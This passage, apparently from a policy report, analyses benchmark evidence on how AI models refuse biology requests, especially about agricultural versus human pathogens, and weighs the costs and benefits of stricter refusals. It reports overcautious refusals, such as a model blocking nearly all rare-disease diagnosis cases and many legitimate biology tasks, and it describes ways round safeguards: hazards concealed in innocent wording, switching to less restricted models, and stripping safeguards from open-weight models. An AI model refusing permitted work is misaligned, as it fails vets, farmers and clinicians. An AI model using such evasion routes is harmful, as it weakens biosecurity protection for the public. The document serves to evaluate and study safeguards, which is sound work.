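Refusing in seven of ten runs is also a loose standard for safety. If a model refuses a prompt 70 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, it will refuse three times in a row about 34 percent of the time (0.7³), so a user who asks three times will get at least one answer about two times in three. The four models may have refused all ten times, but the inference doesn't establish that.

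Only 10 of the 398 dangerous prompts drew refusals from all 52 models in at least seven of ten runs, and none of the 10 was agricultural. For each of the 20 agricultural prompts, then, at least one model often answered. But the same is true of nearly all the prompts about human disease. A random selection of 10 prompts from the 398 would include no agricultural ones about 59 percent of the time, so this result is not a sign that models refuse agricultural prompts less often.

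### How much 11 prompts can show

A perfect record on 11 prompts is weaker evidence than it looks. Imagine a large pool of similar high-impact prompts, and let *f* be the share that a model would fail to refuse reliably. If the 11 prompts are a random sample from the pool, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *f*)¹¹. The highest value of *f* that is compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

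(1 − *f*)¹¹ = 0.05

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 0.24

The true failure rate could therefore be as high as 24 percent. The 3/*n* shortcut for events not yet observed gives 27 percent because it slightly overestimates the limit for small samples.

Over all 398 dangerous prompts, the four models failed on 14, 20, 22 and 24, or between 3.5 and 6 percent. A perfect record on 11 agriculture prompts does not rule out a 24 percent failure rate on that subject, which would be at least four times a model's overall rate. It also does not show that agriculture is better protected than other subjects. A model with the same failure rate on every subject would have about a 51 percent chance of a perfect record on 11 prompts if that rate were 6 percent, and a 68 percent chance if it were 3.5 percent.

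All four models saw the same 11 prompts, so it would be a mistake to count their results as no failures in 4 × 11 = 44 independent attempts, which would lower the upper limit on the failure rate to about 7 percent. If those prompts happened to be easy to recognise as dangerous, all four models would refuse them, but all four might fail on a different set. The models also come from one developer and probably share much of their training and many of their filters. The combined record is good evidence that these models reliably refuse these particular prompts, but it adds little about other agricultural prompts.

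The ten runs of each prompt raise the same problem. They make 110 attempts per model, but a model that refuses a prompt once will usually refuse it again. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample = 110 / (1 + 9*ρ*)

Here *ρ* measures how closely runs of the same prompt agree, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical results. If *ρ* is 0.8, the 110 attempts provide only as much information as about 13 independent ones. Finding out how a model responds to the subject requires new prompts, because repeating a prompt only helps to show how the model responds to that prompt.

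### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of dangerous prompts about human pathogens and 85 percent of equally dangerous prompts about agricultural ones. This is a serious gap, because the share of dangerous requests that the model answers triples from 5 to 15 percent. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and no more than a 5 percent chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. For two separate groups of prompts, those standards require about this many in each:

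*n* ≈ 2.8² × [(0.95 × 0.05) + (0.85 × 0.15)] / (0.95 − 0.85)² ≈ 137

In the formula, the 2.8 comes from the two error rates, the figures in square brackets measure how much the results vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the gap. More exact versions give slightly higher answers, so 140 prompts per group is a reasonable target. BioTIER's two agricultural themes have 20 prompts in total.

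BioTIER has plenty of other prompts to compare them with, but that helps less than it might seem, because the smaller group causes most of the uncertainty. With 20 agricultural prompts and 378 others, the smallest fall from 95 percent that the test could reliably detect is about 30 percentage points:

2.8 × √[(0.95 × 0.05)/378 + (0.65 × 0.35)/20] ≈ 0.30

The refusal rate on agriculture would have to drop to about 65 percent for the fall to be detectable. Using all 58 prompts on agricultural pathogens would reduce the detectable fall to about 15 points, but those prompts come from themes with quite different kinds of request, so part of any difference might be unrelated to agriculture.

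Models with average safeguards need even larger tests, because results vary most by chance when the refusal rate is near 50 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 percent of the dangerous prompts, and detecting a fall to 56 percent would take about 370 prompts in each group. If it refused agricultural prompts at the same rate, it could easily refuse anywhere from 4 to 10 of the 11 high-impact prompts by chance. A model that refuses only about 6 percent of dangerous prompts can't refuse agricultural ones much less often, and its main problem is that it answers almost all dangerous prompts.

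Testing many models also creates a risk of false alarms. Even if all 52 treated agriculture exactly like other subjects, a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate would still find a difference in two or three of them on average (52 × 0.05 = 2.6). A researcher with SecureBio's full data could therefore find a few models that seem weak on crops by chance alone. Repeating the test with new prompts would show which differences were real.

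Matched pairs of prompts would allow a smaller test because they remove differences in wording and detail. About 75 pairs would be enough to detect a fall in the refusal rate from 95 to 85 percent in the most favourable case, where the model answers the agricultural version whenever it answers the human one. The test would need more pairs if the model often refused only one version, sometimes the human one and sometimes the agricultural one.

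## Experiments on what triggers a biology refusal

Existing benchmarks contain too few agricultural prompts to measure a refusal gap directly, but experiments on what triggers refusals offer some indirect evidence. A researcher who knew the trigger could predict how a model would respond to questions about foot-and-mouth disease virus or a wheat rust without testing each one. These experiments weren't designed to compare human and agricultural pathogens, so the predictions still need to be tested.

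### Three explanations and what they predict

Famous names such as smallpox and Ebola might trigger refusals because models and filters have learned to associate them with harm. If so, agricultural pathogens would trigger fewer refusals than human ones, and the gap would be widest for agricultural diseases that only specialists know.

General words such as "pathogen", "virulence" and "toxin" might instead trigger refusals. Plant pathologists use these words as much as doctors do. A safeguard that reacted to them would refuse questions about wheat diseases and human diseases at about the same rate, and would block many harmless questions about both.

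Refusals might instead follow official lists, because a developer could base its training examples and filter rules on the US Select Agent list. A model would then treat foot-and-mouth disease virus much like smallpox virus, since both are on the list, but would answer questions about an unlisted crop disease such as wheat leaf rust.

The table gives the number of refusals each explanation predicts, compared with the same request about smallpox.

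| Trigger | Foot-and-mouth disease virus | Wheat leaf rust | Little-known human pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous names | Fewer | Far fewer | Far fewer |
| General words | About as many | About as many | About as many |
| Official lists | About as many | Far fewer | Depends on whether it is listed |

A typical request about smallpox names a famous disease, contains a word such as "virus" and concerns a select agent. If a model refuses, any combination of these features could be the reason, as could something else, such as the kind of help requested or the purpose the user gives. An experiment can test the effect of one feature by changing it and keeping the rest of the request the same.

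### Matched requests about proteins

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, came closest to such an experiment. They took 47 tasks in protein design and wrote each one in three versions, which ask for the same work on different proteins:

- the benign version concerns a human protein, such as one that a cancer drug might target;
- the borderline version concerns a protein from an organism that laboratories handle at biosafety level 3, or that the World Health Organization (WHO) calls a priority pathogen;
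- the dual-use version concerns a protein from a select agent or a biosafety level 4 organism, or one that a public protein database labels as a toxin.

Biosafety levels rank laboratory precautions from 1 to 4, largely by the danger to the people who work there.

In May 2026 the researchers gave 19 models each of the 141 prompts five times. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1 percent for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6 percent for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Across all models, the rate rose from 20 percent for human proteins to 34 percent for the borderline tier and 42 percent for the dual-use tier.

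Refusal rates differed widely by developer. Anthropic's four models refused 44 percent of the human-protein requests, about 93 percent of the borderline ones and every dual-use one, while the other developers' models averaged 13, 17 and 25 percent respectively. After adjusting for task and tier, Weidener and colleagues estimated that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 6 to 78, because the test included only four Anthropic models.

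The study sorted refusals into 16 reason codes, using a panel of AI judges, and 99.8 percent of the refusals by Anthropic's models received the same code, for citing a safety policy. Weidener and colleagues took this as a sign that the refusals were a few stock messages, with little reasoning about individual cases. The scoring method weakens that evidence, because the researchers automatically gave this code to responses marked as filtered, without showing them to the judges. In a follow-up test, most refusals by Anthropic's models were filtered responses. The uniform code therefore suggests that a provider filter did most of the refusing, but it doesn't show what triggered the filter.

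The follow-up test used 36 of the prompts on five models and varied the general instructions that a model receives before the user's request. Different instructions changed the overall refusal rates of two Claude models by less than 7 percentage points, while the rates of the other three models changed by 27 to 87 points. The small change in the Claude models also suggests that a filter outside the model was responsible for their refusals, since such instructions may have little effect on a filter.

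One of the instructions told the model that the user was a qualified biomedical researcher doing approved work. With that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 62 percent of the human-protein requests, up from 42 percent under the original instructions. The result is based on 12 prompts, but it gives vets and plant breeders little reason to expect that describing their job would reduce refusals.

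### Youden's J

A high refusal rate can mean that a model recognises danger or that it refuses almost everything. Weidener and colleagues separated the two with Youden's J, a measure from medical testing:

*J* = share of dangerous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

Suppose a model refuses nine of ten dangerous requests and three of ten harmless ones. Its score is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A model that refuses all 20 requests scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a model that refuses none. A perfect model scores 1, and a negative score means that the model refuses harmless requests more often than dangerous ones.

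The researchers calculated *J* in two ways, both using the human-protein requests as the harmless ones. The first counts the dual-use versions of the 47 tasks as the dangerous requests. The second instead uses 15 separate prompts that openly ask for help with something harmful.

| Model | Harmless refused | Dual-use refused | *J* from dual-use | Openly harmful refused | *J* from openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
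| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100% | 0.68 | 100% | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96.0% | 0.92 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 1.3% | 0.01 |

Grok 4.20 scores best on both versions of *J*, although it came seventh by overall refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 refused the most and scores close to zero. Claude Opus 4.7 scores much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, which had a *J* of 0.67. Both refused every dual-use request, but Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many of the harmless ones. The online leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, ranks models by the second version of *J*, which puts Gemini 3.1 Pro near the top. It also includes Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 0.43, though a partly different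 panel of judges marked its answers.

*J* depends on which requests the researchers count as dangerous, and benchmarks classify similar requests differently. RefusalBench includes a request for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin among its dual-use tasks, and a refusal counts as correct. In BioSecBench-Refusal, a request for peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, a step towards an antivenom, is classed as legitimate, and refusing it counts as a sign of strictness. A request for a molecule that binds to a protein of foot-and-mouth disease virus would be just as hard to classify, because it might well come from someone working on a treatment or a diagnostic test.

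A model can also have equal *J* scores for human and agricultural pathogens while refusing at different rates. If it refused 90 percent of dangerous requests about human pathogens and 30 percent of harmless ones, its *J* for human disease would be 0.6. If it refused 60 percent of dangerous requests about agricultural pathogens and no harmless ones, its *J* for agriculture would also be 0.6, even though both refusal rates were 30 percentage points lower. *J* measures how well a model separates dangerous requests from harmless ones, so a study of agriculture would also have to report the refusal rate for each.

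### Evidence on official lists

RefusalBench's tiers are based partly on the official Select Agent list, so its results offer some evidence on whether listing a pathogen affects refusals. Listing seems to have mattered little for Anthropic's models, which refused every borderline and dual-use request in seven of the eight kinds of task. The borderline organisms include the tuberculosis bacterium, which is not a select agent, so a safeguard based only on the list would have let requests about it through.

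The same models also refused many requests about human proteins, which are on no list of pathogens. In BioTIER, the strictest Claude models reliably refused the high-impact agricultural prompts, even though none of them involves a select agent. Those pathogens might still be on the Australia Group's lists, so this result is evidence only against the select agent list as the trigger for refusals.

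Grok 4.20's results fit the list explanation better. Its refusal rate rose from 54 percent in the borderline tier to 82 percent in the dual-use tier, and GPT-5.5's rose from 52 to 88 percent. But the sample dual-use prompt that Weidener and colleagues published explicitly describes its target as a "select agent." If other prompts do the same, a model could refuse because of the phrase, even if it had never learned which organisms are on the list. The organisms in the higher tier are also generally more dangerous, so a model that refused based on danger rather than the list would show the same rise.

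The benign tier contains only human proteins, so a filter that reacted to the name of any microbe, however harmless, would refuse more in the two upper tiers and appear to be responding to danger. Requests about baker's yeast or the bacteria in yoghurt would have tested for this.

### Agricultural pathogens in RefusalBench

Weidener and colleagues' RefusalBench paper names three proteins, but none can be used to test refusals about agriculture separately. One is human, one comes from the tuberculosis bacterium, and one is a toxin from *Staphylococcus aureus*. This bacterium causes udder infections in dairy cows, but the toxin also makes people ill, so, like anthrax, it is a poor test case. The paper reports refusals by model, tier and task, but not by the host that a pathogen infects.

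The tier rules also make some agricultural pathogens unlikely to appear. The WHO's priorities concern human health, and biosafety levels mainly reflect danger to people, so a livestock or crop disease could enter mainly through the Select Agent list. A protein from foot-and-mouth disease virus would qualify for the dual-use tier, but one from wheat leaf rust would fit none of the three tiers, because the benign tier accepts only human proteins.

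Wheat stem rust is a harder case because the paper gives two versions of its rules. The main definition of the dual-use tier does not mention the Australia Group, whose plant list includes stem rust, but in the section on the 15 openly harmful prompts, an Australia Group listing is enough to qualify. Under either version, RefusalBench could compare a listed crop disease with a listed human one, but it could not test an unlisted crop disease, the case for which the list explanation gives the clearest prediction.

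### The task and the stated purpose

Some of the largest differences in RefusalBench are between types of task rather than between organisms. For requests about human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 10 percent of structure-prediction tasks and 84 percent of enzyme-design tasks. They refused 35 percent of borderline requests for data-analysis code and every borderline request in the other seven categories. Weidener and colleagues had ranked the tasks in advance by how directly someone could use the results, and refusal rates broadly followed that ranking.

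A filter that only looks for disease names would not easily explain this, since the human-protein prompts mention no pathogen. Weidener and colleagues add that they can't rule out that other keywords triggered the refusals, because they did not reword the prompts or remove words one at a time. Other developers' safeguards follow different patterns. GPT-5.5 refused 97 percent of the coding tasks across all three tiers but only 57 percent of the structure predictions, nearly the reverse of Anthropic's order. A study that asked for code in its livestock prompts and for enzyme designs in its human ones could therefore find a gap in refusal rates in either direction, depending on the model.

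The purpose of a request mattered even more for some models. Weidener and colleagues wrote the 15 openly harmful prompts about proteins from the same group as the dual-use tier, but requested practical help towards a harmful result in each one and removed any mention of medicine or defence. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17 percent of the dual-use requests and 96 percent of the openly harmful ones. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, the rates were 7 and 89 percent.

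Mentioning a dangerous organism seldom made these two models refuse, whether the organism was famous, listed or both. They would probably treat an openly malicious request about a cattle virus much as they treat one about a human virus, if they classify an epidemic among cattle as a serious harm. No published experiment has tested whether they do. When a user gives no purpose, the models would probably answer most questions about either kind of pathogen, so any gap in refusal rates would be small.

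### Alarming words and hidden hazards

BioSecBench-Refusal tests whether models detect danger in innocently worded requests. Its 46 hazard tasks are fictional requests that read like ordinary laboratory work, with the danger hidden in an attached file or implied by the data. Its 61 routine tasks come from published research and often contain alarming words. Wintermute and colleagues ran each task three times on 16 combinations of model and agent software.

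Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the concealed hazards. The two rates correlated at 0.91, which the researchers attribute to surface wording, although general strictness could also produce it. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazards, which is better evidence for wording, because a strict provider that was attentive to danger would refuse the hazards more often. The result makes sense if safeguards react to terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", which are common in the routine tasks and which the writers of the hazard tasks tried to avoid.

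The routine and hazard tasks are not matched pairs, which weakens the comparison. They differ in subject as well as wording, and some routine tasks concern dangerous organisms that a cautious provider might reasonably block. The excess of routine refusals also grew between biosafety levels 1 and 3, but tasks at higher levels tend both to contain more alarming words and to name better-known diseases. The experiment is therefore evidence that wording triggers refusals, but it does not separate the effect of general words from that of well-known disease names.

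Wintermute and colleagues labelled every task by type of agent and by organism, and their specialists covered plant biology among other fields, but they did not publish refusal rates by either label. Their data might show whether tasks about plants or livestock draw fewer refusals, although the numbers would be small. In a related benchmark, *BioSecBench-Function*, Wang, Xu and colleagues tested how well AI agents interpret experimental data on viruses, bacteria and toxins. They deliberately withheld the breakdown of refusals by class of organism, but offer it to qualified partners on request.

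In BioSecBench-Function, provider filters caused every refusal by Anthropic's models, 99 percent of those by OpenAI's, and 97 percent of those by Google's. xAI's Grok models refused only 9 times in 1,332 runs, and each time the model itself declined. Explaining refusals on such tasks for the other three developers therefore mostly requires finding out what triggers their filters.

The software a model runs in can also affect how often it refuses. Claude Opus 5 refused 17 percent of the tasks in Anthropic's own agent software and 9 percent of the same tasks in a simpler program, so the difference must have come from how each program presented or carried out the work. Researchers comparing refusals on cattle diseases with refusals on human ones would need to use the same software for both.

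Models can sometimes recognise a hazard despite misleading wording. Wintermute and colleagues also asked them to judge whether each task was safe, without carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and the Grok models then rejected between 14.5 and 19.6 percent of the concealed hazards, compared with 13 percent when they received the tasks as ordinary requests. The gain is small and based on few judgements, because filters had blocked so many of the attempts. More recent models may do better. LatchBio, the company where several of the researchers work, later reported that the current version of Grok 4.6 had the best combined score of any model it had tested on the benchmark. A model that judges the biology for itself could still refuse less often for crop and livestock diseases than for human ones if it knows less about which of them are dangerous.

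### Well-known disease names

The closest evidence on whether well-known names trigger refusals comes from a test of filters that anyone can download. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* describes running six of these filters on 40 routine tasks and 33 concealed hazards from BioSecBench-Refusal. The routine tasks blocked most often all involved a recognisable disease or hazard. Tasks on *Salmonella*, malaria control, multiple sclerosis and a virus that causes meningitis were each blocked by five of the six filters. Four filters blocked a task on a diagnostic test for Ebola.

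Multiple sclerosis, the subject of one task, is not an infection and has no pathogen to regulate. The filters may have learned to associate its well-known name with harm to people, though LatchBio calls this explanation speculation. LatchBio did not report a matching set of tasks about obscure diseases, which would be needed to tell how much the names contributed. The attached data may also have caused the filters to mislabel tasks. One filter labelled a diagnostic test for Ebola as misuse of computer code, and another labelled a malaria project as sexual content.

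The filters were poor at recognising danger in general. Llama Guard 4, which caught the most hazards, blocked 76 percent of them but also 55 percent of the legitimate tasks, so its *J* is only 0.21. gpt-oss-safeguard classified a request that presented a hidden hazard as crop improvement as legitimate work, but it also missed 25 of the 33 hazards, so its error on one crop task is weak evidence of a blind spot for agriculture. Most of these filters are general safety tools not trained specifically in biology, and they may work quite differently from the private ones that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use.

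*BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) suggests that refusals follow a subject's legality and cultural fame more closely than its biological danger. DeLeeuw built the project over a weekend and tested five small models that run on a home computer. To separate danger from reputation, he asked some of them about psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms, which is illegal under US federal law but is not a biological weapon. Gemma 2, a small Google model, refused between 25 and 50 percent of the questions about growing the mushrooms and none of the questions about hazardous biology. In a comparison of drugs, questions about growing cannabis drew no refusals, although federal law puts cannabis in the same category as psilocybin.

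These results are weaker than they appear. Each drug category had three or four prompts, so a single refusal could change a rate by 25 percentage points or more, though a repeat with 27 prompts gave results in the same direction. Gemma 2 had also given evasive replies to all of the hazardous biology questions. Many of those prompts were worded like category labels, and when DeLeeuw used 100 explicit questions generated by another AI model, Gemma 2 refused 67, a higher rate than for psilocybin. The other two models in the drug test, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, refused hazardous biology questions far more often than psilocybin questions from the start.

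DeLeeuw also found activity associated with refusing inside Gemma 2 on 82 of 100 harmless biology prompts, even though the model answered most of them. The project's website, *BioRefusalAudit Interactive Explorer*, says a similar signal detects biology rather than hazard, because it appeared more often with harmless prompts (87 percent) than with hazardous ones (73 percent). This fits the general-words explanation better than the one based on fame. But DeLeeuw identified the activity by statistics alone, and later inspection linked much of it to ordinary technical vocabulary. Results from models this small also may not apply to the leading ones.

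A preliminary test from 2026 kept the disease the same and changed only its name. According to *African Ethnoveterinary Terminology Creates Blind Spots in AI Biosecurity Guardrails*, safeguards were less likely to respond when a request used local African veterinary vocabulary than when it used standard English. The design is sensible because the danger of the disease cannot explain the difference. However, the test covered only one disease, which also infects people, and the paper gives no counts and does not clearly identify the model. A model that doesn't recognise a disease is also unlikely to give accurate help with it, so such a missed refusal may do little harm.

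### Which explanation fits best

The evidence suggests that a prompt's wording does more to trigger refusals than a pathogen's presence on an official list. Filters and models refused many legitimate tasks that contained alarming words and accepted many dangerous tasks that did not contain them. Claude models also refused borderline pathogens almost as often as select agents. Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.5 had higher refusal rates in the dual-use tier, which may partly reflect official listing, but RefusalBench cannot separate that effect from the effects of the phrase "select agent" or a real difference in danger.

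The evidence that general alarming words trigger refusals is slightly stronger than the evidence that famous disease names do. The support for general words comes mainly from BioSecBench-Refusal, a test of leading commercial models, while the support for famous names comes from free filters, a weekend project and a test of one disease. General words can also explain refusals on tasks that name no famous disease, if other technical terms count as alarming. But well-known diseases and alarming words appear together so often that the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Neither explanation is complete, because RefusalBench found that the kind of task and the stated purpose can change refusal rates by more than 70 percentage points.

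If general words are the main trigger, models should refuse technical questions about foot-and-mouth disease virus and wheat leaf rust about as often as similar questions about human pathogens. Any gap would then depend on how people phrase their questions. Models might refuse a plant pathologist who writes about virulence genes as often as a virologist, but they would rarely refuse a farmer who describes a sick crop in everyday terms. If famous names matter more, the gap would be wider, especially for crop diseases, because few people outside farming have heard of them.

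No published study has given a model the same request about human, livestock and crop pathogens of similar danger. Nor has anyone compared famous and obscure pathogens within each group, or removed the alarming words from a request while keeping the pathogen's name. Wheat rusts would be especially useful for testing whether official lists affect refusals, because stem rust and leaf rust are similar fungi that attack the same crop, but only stem rust is on the Australia Group's list.

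## Arguments for and against stricter refusals on agricultural pathogens

Developers have to decide how strict to be about agricultural pathogens before anyone has run the experiments that would show whether a refusal gap exists. One option is parity, which means refusing requests about agricultural pathogens as often as equally dangerous requests about human ones. Under parity, a model could still be less strict about most cattle diseases than about smallpox, because most cattle diseases are far less dangerous.

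### The case for parity

The argument for parity depends on four premises:

- an attack on livestock or crops could do very great damage;
- lost food and income harm people, even when the disease infects nobody;
- a known weakness in the safeguards would attract misuse;
- refusals make an attack less likely to succeed.

There is good evidence that agricultural pathogens can do great damage. Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak was as serious as an attack with 850 casualties, if financial losses are converted into casualties at the rate California's law implies. Few people would want a model to help cause either.

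The harm from a crop failure depends on where it happens. After potato blight reached Ireland in 1845, about a million people died of hunger and disease, although poverty and government policy made the famine much worse. A rich country can import food, and the National Research Council's panel thought even a large attack would probably not cause famine in the United States. A family that eats what it grows has less protection, and its losses count for little under a threshold set in dollars because the crop has a low market price. Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* mentions famine and plague as things that one person with minimal training might cause, but it deals mainly with human disease.

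The evidence that weaker refusals on agricultural pathogens would attract misuse is more mixed. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which researchers had asked Claude for help with potentially dangerous biology. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, describes a user at a military research institute who wanted help with a grant application for work on a mosquito-borne human virus. When Claude refused, the user tried less restricted models. So people do look for weaker safeguards, but this user changed models and kept the same pathogen. Somebody who wants to kill people gains little from information about wheat pathogens, so weaker refusals there would mainly help people who already wanted to damage farming.

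Most of the dispute is about the remaining premise, that refusals make an attack less likely to succeed.

### Fewer direct deaths

Even a severe livestock epidemic directly kills few people, whereas a pandemic can kill millions. RAND (2026) designed its strategy against AI-enabled biological attacks for events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which is far larger than any outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease would be.

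The greater severity of human pandemics is a good reason to test models on pandemic viruses first, but a weaker reason to answer a request that would help someone infect a herd. Parity means treating equally dangerous requests alike, so it already accounts for severity. A developer who has built a filter for human pathogens can extend it to cattle diseases without giving up protection for people. The drawback is that a wider filter would also block legitimate questions about cattle.

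### Whether knowledge is what stops attackers

A refusal only withholds information, and an attacker needs much more than information. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information from a model "one small step" on a long path and says that technical, operational and motivational barriers remain throughout. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* similarly argues that nobody can manufacture a virus without vital parts of the biology supply chain, whatever advice an AI model gives. The 2025 laboratory trial also supports this view, since novices with AI models did no better on the core tasks than novices without them.

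Other researchers think that expertise has been a major barrier and that models are lowering it. Zhang and colleagues found that safeguards did little to stop novices from getting help with computer-based biology tasks, and that the help often raised their scores to expert level or above. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) says that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the engineering of a pathogen. According to the Belfer Center's report, the need for laboratories, equipment and trained staff still holds attackers back, but less than it used to. All of this evidence comes from work on human disease or on biology in general, so how far it applies to farm diseases is uncertain.

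Knowledge can matter without being the main obstacle. Let *k*₀ be the chance that an attacker knows enough without a model's help, *k*₁ the chance with it, and *m* the chance that everything else goes right. If these are independent, the uplift is:

*p*₁ − *p*₀ = (*k*₁ − *k*₀) × *m*

Suppose a model's help raises an attacker's chance of knowing enough from 20 to 50 percent, and everything else goes right only 1 percent of the time. The help then raises the chance of a successful attack by 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. For an outbreak that costs $17 billion, roughly the British total, that adds about $51 million to the expected loss from one serious attempt. These inputs are invented, but the calculation shows that information can be worth withholding even when other barriers stop 99 attackers in 100.

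The uplift is smaller when the attacker could easily learn the same thing elsewhere, because *k*₀ is then already high. Wintermute and colleagues point out that a model which refuses tasks taken from published research is stricter than the journals that published it. The same applies to advice that veterinary and farming bodies publish. The case for refusal is therefore stronger when a request calls for specialist judgement that a novice could not get from reading.

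### More permissive models

An attacker can also ask a different model. RAND researchers tested several open-weight models and found them roughly as capable as the leading commercial ones. RAND described removing their safeguards as "pretty trivial and low-cost". If so, stricter refusals from Claude or ChatGPT would inconvenience vets without stopping a determined attacker, who could download an open-weight model instead.

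That objection applies equally to human pathogens, so anyone who fully accepts it should want weaker refusals on smallpox too. This makes it an argument against refusals in general, not against treating agricultural and human pathogens alike. It also assumes a capable, persistent attacker, but some people would give up after a refusal or lack the skill to modify a model.

Refusals by a commercial provider are also useful because the provider can investigate the attempt. In the grant application case, Anthropic's automated filters flagged the request. Leong reports that the company then banned accounts and shared its findings on all five cases with governments and other organisations. Anthropic would not have known about a similar request made to a downloaded model.

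### Costs to vets, breeders and farmers

There is very little evidence about the refusals that vets, plant pathologists, breeders and extension workers (advisers who bring research to farmers) met in 2025 and 2026. No published survey covers these professions, and no provider has released a count of their blocked questions. Benchmarks show that strict models refuse many legitimate biology tasks, but hardly any of those tasks resemble everyday work on a farm or in a veterinary clinic. The best measurements come from human medicine.

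Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect on eight sets of medical questions. Fable 5 refused 17 percent of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams and 20 percent of questions about research abstracts. On a test of rare disease diagnosis, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused none of those cases and almost none of the exam questions.

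Many of the refused cases were inherited metabolic disorders in children, which involve no pathogen. Fable 5 still refused 91 percent of the cases it had refused before when the request was reworded to remove its clinical role. Basic science accounted for 92 percent of the exam questions it refused but only 45 percent of those it answered. Fable 5 might also have refused a vet who asked how a disease damages tissue, though nobody tested this.

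Anthropic narrowed the filter on 7 August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change reduced biology-related blocks by about 85 percent in the company's own tests. A blocked question goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, so the user should still get an answer. But Okonkwo and colleagues, who used Anthropic's programming interface in July, found no sign of this handover in any of 1,945 refusals. Users of a farming app built on the same interface could therefore get no answer when a question is blocked.

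After the August update, Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model. Anthropic did not restrict these categories to human disease, so they probably cover research on foot-and-mouth disease virus as much as research on influenza. Wheat rust is a fungus, so it is less clear whether they cover it. Anthropic's explanation for the strictness also applies to animal diseases. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against, so a legitimate request can look very like a dangerous one.

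Farmers who describe a problem in everyday words may still get refusals when they use an app, because the app's developer usually adds hidden instructions about diseases and treatments to every question. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters* advises developers whose applications don't need biology to avoid the subject where possible, but this doesn't help the developer of an app that diagnoses crop disease.

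Developers of farming chatbots worry about different dangers. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) lists pesticide doses, mistaken diagnoses and food safety among its high-risk questions. In its design, the chatbot checks the evidence before answering, and refuses or passes the question to a person if the evidence is too weak. This works well where someone is available to take the question.

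Refusals may therefore harm farmers far from a laboratory the most. If a chatbot refuses to answer, a farmer near a town can ring a vet or send off a sample, but one who is days from the nearest vet may have no other source of advice, and infected animals can mix with healthy ones in the meantime. Delay also harms neighbouring farms, as it did in Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak. A chatbot is a poor substitute for a laboratory test, but it can tell a farmer to separate the sick animals and report the disease.

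Zhang and colleagues observe that outright refusals are often less effective than plausible but incorrect answers. Giving incorrect answers would be dangerous in farming, whatever its merits in a virology laboratory, because a misled vet might treat the wrong disease when a refusal would have told them to look elsewhere.

### An illustrative filter

Suppose a model receives one million questions about livestock disease, and ten of them are malicious. A filter blocks 90 percent of the malicious questions and 5 percent of the rest:

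10 × 0.90 = 9 malicious questions blocked

999,990 × 0.05 ≈ 50,000 legitimate questions blocked

The filter is right about 95 percent of the time, but malicious questions are so rare that it blocks more than 5,500 legitimate questions for each malicious one it blocks. A narrower filter would miss a few more malicious questions but block far fewer legitimate ones. The table uses invented rates for all three filters.

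| Filter | Malicious questions blocked | Malicious questions answered | Legitimate questions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad (stops 90% and 5%) | 9 | 1 | 50,000 |
| Narrower (stops 80% and 1%) | 8 | 2 | 10,000 |
| Very narrow (stops 70% and 0.1%) | 7 | 3 | 1,000 |

Moving from the broad filter to the narrower one spares 40,000 legitimate users and lets one more malicious question through. If each wrongly blocked question wastes $10 of someone's time, the broad filter costs an extra $400,000. To be worth that, blocking the one additional question must have at least this chance of preventing an outbreak like Britain's:

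$400,000 / $17 billion ≈ 1 in 42,500

With the uplift of 0.003 from the earlier example, the broad filter would easily pass that threshold if everyone who asked a malicious question went on to attempt an attack. But suppose only one in a hundred of these people would attempt an attack, and only one in ten of those would fail to find the answer elsewhere. The chance then falls to 0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 1 in 333,000, and the narrower filter is the better choice. The disagreement over parity is largely about those fractions, which nobody has measured. The $10 is also a guess, and it is too low if a blocked question delays the discovery of an epidemic.

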